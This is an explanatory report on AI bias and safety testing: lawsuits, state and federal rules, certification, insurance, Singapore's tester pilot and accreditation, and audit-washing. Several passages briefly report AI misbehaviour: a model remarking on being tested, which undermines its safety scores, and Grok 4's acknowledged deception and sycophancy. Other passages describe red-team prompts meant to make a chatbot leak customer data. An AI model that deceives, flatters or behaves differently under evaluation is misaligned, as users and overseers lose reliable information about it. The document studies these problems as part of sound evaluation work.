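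No test can confirm that a tool won't produce biased results, although Manatt advises employers to test beforehand for that purpose. If an employer says its test did confirm this, the other side can easily challenge the claim. A record that states how large a gap the test could have missed, and when the employer planned to check again, would be more credible.

The incentive to test is strong enough that David Walton, an employers' lawyer at Fisher & Phillips, calls the rules "kind of a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit" in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*. He is right that an employer that has done no testing will find it harder to defend itself. But a real mandate, such as New York City's, specifies in advance which figures employers must produce. In California, employers have to guess what a court will find adequate, which makes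 planning harder but also makes it riskier to do the minimum.

### A lender that had not tested

Massachusetts took a similar position on lending without writing a special rule for AI. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact and that the models had put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment.

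One disputed input was the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that using it disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Two people with the same income and debts could get different scores because their colleges had different default rates. Until 2023, the company also automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, which gives permanent residence.

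A parity test comparing approval rates and loan terms by race could have revealed the problem with the college input, but swapping the names on applications could not. The settlement requires Earnest to set up written policies and regular testing for its models. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true, but the case shows that a state may treat not testing as a failing in itself.

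### When test records help the other side

Testing may produce evidence that causes a company to lose a lawsuit. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A report showing that a tool selected women at 60% of the rate for men could help applicants prove both that the disparity existed and that the company knew about it.

Some companies have lawyers commission their tests, hoping that the confidentiality of legal advice will cover the results. But a company generally can't show a court its favourable tests while keeping unfavourable ones on the same subject secret, so one that wants to use testing as a defence in California has to be ready to disclose the results.

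The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination by lenders, lets them keep the results of some voluntary tests confidential if they act to correct any likely violation. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to a branch to pose as customers. Most parity tests don't qualify because they statistically analyze existing loan files, even though they are the best tests for finding unintended bias. A perturbation test with invented applicants is more likely to qualify.

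An employer can also break the law by the way it responds to a test result. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it said that an employer may consider how to make an exam fair before anyone takes it.

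That distinction favours testing before deployment. A developer that finds a gap early can choose a different model without taking a promotion or interview away from anyone. An employer that finds the same gap after ranking real applicants has fewer safe options. The worry about damaging records is therefore a better reason to test early and fix problems than to avoid testing. The California rules strengthen this argument because they consider how the employer responded to the results.

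### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on hiring software concerns Workday, whose products handle job applications for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after employers using its platform rejected him more than a hundred times. In 2024 the court let him argue that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

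In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people to join an age discrimination claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She found that the company's headquarters in the state gave those claims a sufficient basis, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

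On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject wider group claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says it "made none of the decisions" in dispute. The three features that the applicants challenge came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. The hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

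The dispute about grouping is largely about test evidence. To proceed together, the applicants need evidence that applies to all of them, such as a statistical comparison showing that a feature gave older people lower scores at every employer. If each employer's settings changed the result, one comparison could not represent all employers. Workday's argument has some scientific support, since Karvonen and Marks found that adding one company's details to a prompt could create a racial gap.

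But the same argument weakens any favourable test result that Workday might offer. If results depend on each customer's configuration, a clean test of the default settings proves little about any of the more than 11,500 organisations that Workday says use its software. An expert could test this by running the same applications through the settings of several dozen employers. A similar gap in results at nearly all of them would support a group claim, while gaps at only a few would support separate cases.

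The defence that customers made the decisions is weaker in practice than it sounds. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who chose candidates after seeing moderately biased recommendations largely reproduced the bias. The experiment didn't involve Workday's products, so it can't show what happened to Mobley, but it suggests that a court should look at how often recruiters departed from the software's ranking before accepting that they decided independently.

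### Publishing tests of the most capable models

Laws on the most advanced general-purpose models rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

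New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the financial news site The Paypers, lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Under both laws, developers write their own safety frameworks. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework, so a company that promises not to release a model above a stated level of risk can no longer quietly drop the promise when a competitor gets ahead. But a developer that commits to "appropriate safeguards" takes on less legal risk than one that publishes a numerical limit, because a vague promise is easier to keep. The law may therefore discourage the precision that would make a framework useful.

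Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York City's hiring audits show that an independent audit isn't necessarily useful. An audit of a frontier developer will be more useful if the auditor can rerun some of the safety tests instead of only checking that the company followed its own procedures.

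The federal government has access to some models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving it access up to 30 days beforehand, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice.

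If that is right, the sale of these models now depends on their test results, but officials have not published a pass mark. Government testers may have expertise and classified information that outside evaluators lack, so they could well catch dangers that others would miss. But a developer can't prepare for a limit it doesn't know, and the public can't tell whether officials held back a model because of its results or for another reason. The EU's approach has the opposite weakness, because its requirements are public but the developer of a hiring tool assesses itself.

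### The retreat on unintended bias

Testing for unintended bias has lost some legal support in the United States, while testing for catastrophic risk has gained it. In May 2026 Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act, until then the most ambitious state law on the subject. The act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would also have had to carry out regular impact assessments. The legislature had already delayed the act to the end of June 2026, so these duties never took effect.

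Critics had objected to the act from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 but stated reservations, including that it regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate, and that compliance could burden small companies. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump argued that the act might force AI models to give false results to avoid differences between groups.

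The point about cost has some merit, because a start-up may lack the hundreds of cases per group that a useful test requires. The point about false results is weaker, because a lender can look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap without falsifying anything, and Gillis and colleagues found such models in most of their searches. That objection does apply when no equally accurate alternative exists and a regulator still demands equal outcomes. The Colorado act required reasonable care, not equal outcomes, but companies feared that enforcers would treat any gap as proof of carelessness.

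Supporters of the act argued that applicants can't discover unintended bias on their own, so the companies that hold the data must be required to look for it. That argument still applies after the repeal, because a person needs some reason to suspect discrimination before using Colorado's ordinary discrimination law, which remains in force.

In July 2026, a federal rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended lenders' liability for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau reasons that the statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits but lacks the wording about effects found in some other civil rights laws, under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims. Supporters also argue that fear of liability pushes lenders to watch racial balance when they should be judging each borrower.

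Opponents reply that regulators had recognised these claims for about half a century, and that Congress knew of the idea when it expanded ECOA in the 1970s. They also point out that intent is a poor test for a model that nobody instructed to discriminate. This second argument is stronger, as the dispute over Earnest's use of college default rates illustrates.

Courts may not have to accept the bureau's reading. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency in charge. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A borrower might therefore convince a court that the bureau misread the law and still recover nothing for decisions the lender made while the rule was in force.

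### The state laws that remain

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims despite the new rule, because the Fair Housing Act allows them. The Supreme Court confirmed this reading of the Act in 2015. State law can also go further than ECOA, as it did in Massachusetts's case against Earnest.

New Jersey moved in the opposite direction from the federal government in December 2025, when its civil rights division adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under the state's discrimination law. The rules cover employment, housing, lending and other areas, and apply to automated tools as well as human decisions. A company can lose a case if a less discriminatory alternative would have met its legitimate needs. The search for a fairer model is therefore still relevant evidence in New Jersey, even though federal regulators no longer require it under ECOA.

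Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Under Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, employers can't defend themselves against discrimination claims by saying that AI made the decision, according to Mills.

A national lender or employer now faces different rules from one state to the next, but it usually runs the same model everywhere. Most of the cost of testing that model for disparate impact is in collecting the data and building the comparison, so a company that has done this for applicants in New Jersey can add those in Texas at little extra cost. Its lawyers may still advise testing only where state law makes the results matter, because the Texas results could become evidence in a lawsuit and the company doesn't need them for a defence under Texas law.

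## How test results are shown to customers

Customers usually see only the test results that the seller chooses to show, although a court can order a company to hand over its test records. The seller may have reduced several hundred test cases to a paragraph, a logo or a percentage. What a customer can learn depends on the kind of document it receives.

| What the buyer gets | Who stands behind it | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
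|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The tests that the developer ran and chose to report | Whether an outsider would get the same results |
| Third-party test report | A testing firm, usually hired by the seller | How one version did on an agreed set of tests | Other risks and later versions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The company has a working system for managing its AI | How any of its products behaves |
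| Insurance tied to testing | An insurer | The insurer accepted a limited financial risk at a certain price | Harm that the policy excludes or caps |

### What developers report about themselves

A system card is the developer's own account of how it tested a model or product. The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019), which proposed publishing a short document with every model, covering its intended use and its results for different groups of people.

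A card is most convincing when it includes something the developer would rather not publish. In its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic disclosed how often the model remarked on being tested, which cast doubt on the company's safety scores. But the developer picks the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which first released Grok 4 without a card. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail about remedies. The updated card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias", so a buyer can't tell whether xAI fixed the problem, stopped testing for it or left out the results.

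Most buyers also use a product that another company has built on the model, with its own instructions and data. Even an excellent model card contains little information about how that product behaves. Karvonen and Marks found, for example, that adding a few details about an employer created a racial gap in hiring decisions.

### A certificate for the company, not the product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A company that follows it sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, monitors them and corrects problems. An outside auditor checks that the company does these things and issues a certificate.

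The certificate does not certify any product's behaviour, because the standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. A vendor whose screening tool selects women at 60% of the men's rate could hold a certificate, as long as it had assessed the disparity, recorded its decision and put someone in charge of dealing with it. The certificate still has some value because a company is more likely to skip testing if no named person is responsible for it. A buyer can treat the certificate as a reason to expect that test results exist, and then ask to see them.

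Companies tend to describe the certificate in grander terms. Cedars Digital (2026), a Singaporean seller of carbon-accounting software, called its certificate a promise that the AI behind its products is "governed properly, without compromise". The auditors examined roughly whether the AI was "governed properly", but not whether this was "without compromise". The certificate is not evidence that the software calculates emissions correctly.

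The certification company SGS issued that certificate, and the consultancy Deloitte advised Cedars Digital on getting it. This separation matters because a certifier that had designed the system would be assessing its own work. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reviews certifiers using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which quotes a rule in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, against giving clients "company-specific advice".

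National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, but neither the accreditor nor the certifier has to run the product. BSI (2025), a British certifier, announced that it was the first in the world to gain accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the UK's national body, and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. BSI profits from that warning, but a buyer can easily check whether an accredited body issued a certificate and which parts of the company it covers.

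### Insurance tied to testing

Some insurers now test an AI system before they cover it. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on a policy from the start-up Armilla, sold through the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Armilla assesses how well a system performs and pays if it later does substantially worse. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it would not pay for a single wrong answer.

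Customers have some reason to trust an insurer's assessment because the insurer loses money if it is too generous, whereas a tester on a fixed fee is paid either way. But the policy insures against a decline in performance, so a chatbot that was right only 85% of the time from the start could be fully insured and never qualify for a payment.

A buyer can learn more from the price of a vendor's insurance than from the fact that the product is insured. Suppose an insurer offers $1 million of cover for a year. If it charges $20,000 and expects at least to break even, it must put the chance of a full loss at 2% or less. At $200,000, it could accept a chance of up to 20%. A vendor paying either price can truthfully advertise that its product is insured. Insurers also have little reason to look for harm that rarely leads to a claim, such as the rejection of qualified applicants who never learn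 why.

### Singapore's pilot with outside testers

A third-party test report can come closest to what a buyer needs, because the tester examines the actual product. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, shows what such testing involves. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, paired 17 organisations that had deployed or built language-model applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers had to run the whole application rather than only test its model or review its documentation. Staff used 12 of the applications, and customers or the public used the other five.

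Each deployer first chose the risks that mattered most to it. By the foundation's count, the most common was inaccurate or incomplete answers, chosen for 15 applications. Breaches of industry rules and unsafe content were each chosen for nine, and unfair bias for only five. One of those five was an interview tool from MIND Interview, whose tester calculated impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, the same figures New York City requires.

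Testers used ready-made benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, mostly to check for general faults such as toxic language. A public benchmark can't contain the right answers to questions about a company's internal documents, and its scoring can misjudge how serious a mistake is. For example, Changi General Hospital used its application to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up checks. A standard score for summaries may give every fact the same weight, but a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary of a colonoscopy report useless.

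The hospital's tester, SoftServe, therefore checked two intermediate steps as well as the final summary. It compared the facts the model had extracted with a version approved by a medical specialist. It then used ordinary code to run those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree, and compared the result with the application's recommendation. If the recommendation was wrong, these checks could show whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

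Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or making suitable data for tailor-made tests, and many of these tests took 50 to 100 hours of staff time in total. Most of the tests used a few hundred cases. By the 3/*n* rule, a system that passes all of 300 cases could still have a failure rate of 1%.

Hiring a specialist does not guarantee sound statistics either. In a guest article in the pilot's report, the co-founder of one testing firm greatly understated how many prompts it takes to catch a rare failure, and the same mistake later appeared in IMDA's Starter Kit.

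IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. Companies were probably more willing to take part because a poor score would stay private. The pilot is good evidence of how testers work, but without the results it provides no evidence of how safe the 17 applications were.

### Four hundred money-laundering reports

The public can learn a lot about how an AI system was tested without seeing the results, as happened with Tookitaki's assistant FinMate. Tookitaki sells banks software for detecting money laundering, and FinMate summarizes each suspicious case and answers investigators' questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro examined FinMate.

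Resaro tested the summaries on 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 that it had corrupted with missing values, typos or impossible figures such as negative ages. It had no real customer data, so it created artificial cases with known facts. Software then extracted the facts from each summary and compared them with the originals to calculate precision and recall.

If a case has ten relevant facts and the summary gives nine, eight of them correct, precision is 89% (eight of nine) and recall is 80% (eight of ten). An investigator needs both figures, because a summary can mislead by inventing a payment or by leaving one out.

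Resaro also sent the chatbot 300 questions. Some were ordinary, and others were meant to make it break the rules, for instance by revealing another customer's personal information.

The work took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's. Even at 50 Singapore dollars an hour, that time would have cost 7,500 dollars. The direct computing costs were only about 290 dollars, partly because access to a language model was free. Running more cases would therefore have been cheap, but writing and checking realistic ones would not have been, because Resaro had to do much of that by hand.

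The published case study gives no precision, recall or refusal rate. Resaro's own account, *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, includes praise from Tookitaki's chief executive and says that the testing helped "confirm governance controls were airtight". A test of 300 questions could not establish that. Even if all 300 had been forbidden requests and the chatbot had refused every one, up to 1% of similar requests might still succeed, and only some of the 300 were forbidden. Tookitaki presumably has the full figures, and a bank considering FinMate should ask for them.

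### Accrediting the testers

After the pilot, IMDA and the foundation opened a permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, a total that appears to include the pilot's 17. The latest 13 included two recruitment tools, a chatbot that guides junior doctors on diagnosis and doses, and another that gives children emotional support.

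A company that wants to hire a tester still has to judge whether the firm is competent. To help companies do this, Singapore's government announced a scheme in May 2026 to accredit testers and planned to launch it by the third quarter, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation began slightly later than planned, on 14 October. The first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to Chee (2026) in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. Four of them had taken part in the pilot, as had PwC's wider group.

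The foundation checks a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts a year. It covers particular kinds of testing, so an accredited firm can't necessarily test every type of AI system, as IMDA's chief executive stressed in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, written before the launch, states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. An assessment covers only the agreed risks at the time of the test. It excludes later updates, differences in how a customer deploys the product, and problems that arise when the product connects to other companies' systems. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risks.

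A seller could easily leave out those limits when describing the results to customers. "Tested by an accredited firm" is true of a chatbot that the firm tested for offensive language in English, even if the customer wants to use it for medical questions in Malay. The customer needs to see what the firm is accredited to test and what it tested.

Other countries are working on the same problem. In August 2026 CREST, which accredits cybersecurity firms, launched a standard and accreditation for those that test the security of AI systems (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The UK government has considered several ways to vouch for AI assurance firms. The main difficulty is that any such scheme would rest on technical standards, which may soon go out of date in such a young field, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*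 by ICAEW, a British accountants' body.

### A common method for testing

Two competent firms can test the same chatbot and report figures that can't be compared, because they used different prompts, judges and definitions of failure. Singapore has proposed an international document on benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the document is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

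ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is still far from finished, so no vendor can yet truthfully claim to meet it. It is an approved work item, and a working group has prepared a draft. The planned document is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and it covers only systems that turn written prompts into written answers.

A shared method could specify what a report must contain, such as the number of prompts, the judge's error rates and the version tested. It would not determine which failures a hospital or a bank can tolerate. It also could not replace the custom tests that most firms in the pilot needed, but it could require testers to describe them in the same way.

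### The US government as a customer

Large customers can demand more than small ones, and in December 2025 the White House budget office set out what federal agencies must request when they buy a language model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as memorandum M-26-04, implements "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. Its two principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

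| What agencies request | Contents |
|---|---|
| Always | A policy on acceptable use; model, system or data cards; guides for users; a way for users to report answers that break the principles |
| If the agency wants more | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests; benchmark scores; standing instructions; content filters; red teaming; changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The memorandum tells them to make the requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

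Hickok, who leads a policy organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomes the aim but objects that vendors test their own systems. The memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards and requires no independent evaluation. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the major developers already had contracts. She describes this gap accurately, but goes too far when she implies that the truth-seeking principle is unworkable because language models have no mechanism for determining facts. An agency can measure how often a model's answers are correct without working out how the model arrives at them.

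The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then turned the principles into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts" to comply, and the June draft removed that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Large technology companies objected to the phrase "unbiased AI principles," among other things, according to Will's (2026) *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

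The final clause mostly drops the phrase. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content, and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

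Although the vendor now promises less, the customer has a broader right to check the model, which partly answers Hickok's objection. An agency should test the model on the day it buys it and keep the results, so that both sides have an agreed starting point for judging whether bias has "materially" increased.

### Two meanings of "unbiased"

The memorandum treats bias as mainly political. Its example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, like those Anthropic uses. It does not call for vendors to report error rates or selection rates by race, sex, age or disability.

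A model can pass a test of ideological neutrality and fail a test of whether it serves different groups equally well, or the reverse. Suppose an agency's chatbot answers questions about benefits correctly 95% of the time when people write in standard English and 80% of the time when they write as many immigrants do. The second group gets wrong answers four times as often, but a test of ideological neutrality would not detect this because the chatbot favors neither party. A test of truthfulness might also miss it, because the chatbot's average accuracy would be 87.5% if the groups were the same size. Another model could serve every group equally well and still write more persuasive essays for one party than for the other.

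The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, so an unintended political lean may not break it. Tests for unequal treatment of groups, by contrast, exist largely to find unintended bias.

Some vendors may worry that the two aims conflict, and that an agency will object if they adjust a model to narrow a gap between groups. The executive order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" an ideological dogma, although the memorandum omits those words from its version of the principle. Measuring the gap carries much less risk, because counting how often a chatbot misleads each group doesn't change its answers. An agency that serves the whole public should ask for those counts separately, since a vendor can comply with M-26-04 without producing them.

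### When claims outrun the tests

IntelliVision's claim that its face-recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" is the clearest example of a claim made without adequate testing. The FTC challenged it, along with the company's claim that a photograph or video could not fool the software. Under the settlement, which the commission made final in January 2025, IntelliVision paid no fine and risks civil penalties only if it breaks the order. A company tempted to exaggerate therefore had little to fear from a first offence beyond publicity and record-keeping.

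Texas brought a similar case over an error rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals an AI product for summarising patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a statement that the model has made up. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data in real time. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had reported its rate correctly, and no court ruled on the dispute.

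Under the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries. At five minutes per summary, this would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A developer can use software to pick out suspicious summaries for review, but must then also know how many severe errors the software misses.

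The rate of severe errors depends on what a company counts as "severe". A company that counts only errors likely to cause death will report a far lower rate than one that also counts a wrong dose noticed in time. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. Explaining the calculation is more useful to a hospital, because its own doctors can then judge whether they would define "severe" the same way.

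### Who pays the tester

In the Singapore sandbox, deployers and testers choose each other after commercial discussions. This is normal in auditing, but it means testers depend on income from companies that want good results. None of the accreditation criteria that the AI Verify Foundation published specifically concerns independence from the client.

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution, not AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared this system with a new one in a randomised experiment. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were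 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and factories under the new system cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A false pollution reading is also easier to expose than a weak bias test. But all the changes could work for AI testing. Singapore could assign accredited firms at random, pay them from a fund that developers finance, and have a second firm repeat a sample of the tests.

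Independence is also possible when the developer pays. Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its software. The researchers examined the source code, disclosed the funding and published their findings as a research paper. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. Few commercial testers could survive without that income. A buyer should at least find out who paid, whether the tester could publish a bad result, and whether the client could change the report.

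### What the tester can see

Even a tester with complete financial independence can miss a fault if the developer gives it too little access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Question sets, paired prompts and ordinary red teaming |
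| White-box | The model's parameters and internal calculations | Stronger attacks, further training to expose hidden abilities, and a search for the cause of a fault |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, code and the developer's own test results | Better-aimed tests and a check for results that the developer left out |

Testers with black-box access, who can only send prompts and read the answers, can prove that a fault exists by finding one harmful answer. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is no fault, because they have to search largely by trial and error. Someone with the model's parameters can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. For claims about bias, the developer's own records may matter most, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a developer that published one measure of fairness tried only that one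 or 20.

The pilot's testers faced milder versions of this problem. Five applications had confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions that hindered testing, and four lacked detailed records of what happened between input and output. Access helped the testing firm Advai refine its attacks on a fact-checking service called CheckMate, because the firm knew how the service passed work from one step to the next.

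Developers object that giving auditors deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could sign legal agreements and work on the developer's premises or through controlled connections. OpenAI let METR investigate after the Hugging Face attack, which shows that a leading developer can give outsiders access if it chooses to.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of the most advanced developers. They range from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Such levels would help buyers, because "audited" can currently mean a week of sending prompts or months of work inside the company.

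### The charge of audit-washing

Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make a harmful product look respectable. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, written for the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, Goodman and Trehu (2022) argued that without agreed standards for who audits what, audits may reassure the public without making anyone safer.

In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and hiring tests, announced that an audit by the consultancy ORCAA had found that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and found that the audit covered only one narrow use. It did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked and that HireVue was then dropping. The audit may have been competent, but the announcement gave the impression that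 it had covered more than it did.

Testing firms respond that audits should be better and that there should be a way to recognise good ones. At an event in Singapore in May 2026, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said that accreditation lets testers prove their competence, independence and consistent methods. April Chin of Resaro said that it also helps to establish a shared definition of a trustworthy product. Both speakers have a commercial interest in this proposal, and the published accreditation criteria support the claim about competence better than the claim about independence.

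The testers are right that refusing all imperfect audits would leave buyers with only the developer's word. But accreditation would not have prevented HireVue's announcement, because the client wrote it. Testers could prevent much audit-washing with contracts that require clients to publish the scope and figures alongside any favourable quotation, and that let the tester correct misleading statements. Testers also sometimes write the advertising themselves, as Resaro did with "airtight".

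### Do certificates change trust?

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about hypothetical high-stakes and low-stakes uses of AI. A certification label significantly increased people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data, but were less sure it could settle whether the system worked well.

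Because the systems were hypothetical, the study could not test whether a label helps people tell good systems from bad ones. A label that raises trust in both equally makes people more willing to use the bad ones.

How much a label should change a buyer's mind depends on how hard it is for a bad product to get one. Let *s* be the share of products that are sound, *a* the share of sound products with the label, and *b* the share of flawed products with it. The chance that a labelled product is sound is then

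*sa* ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Customers can't tell from a label what share of flawed products also carry it, but that share affects how reliable the label is. Suppose that 70% of products are sound and 60% of those carry the label. If half of the flawed products also carry it, a labelled product has a 74% chance of being sound, barely higher than the 70% for any product. If only 5% of the flawed products carry it, the chance is 97%.

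A label can even attract untrustworthy companies. Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. This was probably because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and the requirements were easy to meet. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company settled. Edelman studied privacy seals, not AI certificates, and the result would not apply to a scheme that regularly rejected bad products. A certifier can show that its scheme does this by publishing how many applicants it rejects.

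In July 2026 Singapore's IMDA published guidelines for a more modest kind of label, an "infocard" to help consumers use AI chatbots, according to Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026). Researchers could test such cards by having people use chatbots, some reliable and some with known faults, and showing the card to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If the card works, people who see it should rely less on the faulty chatbots, rather than simply feel better about all of them.
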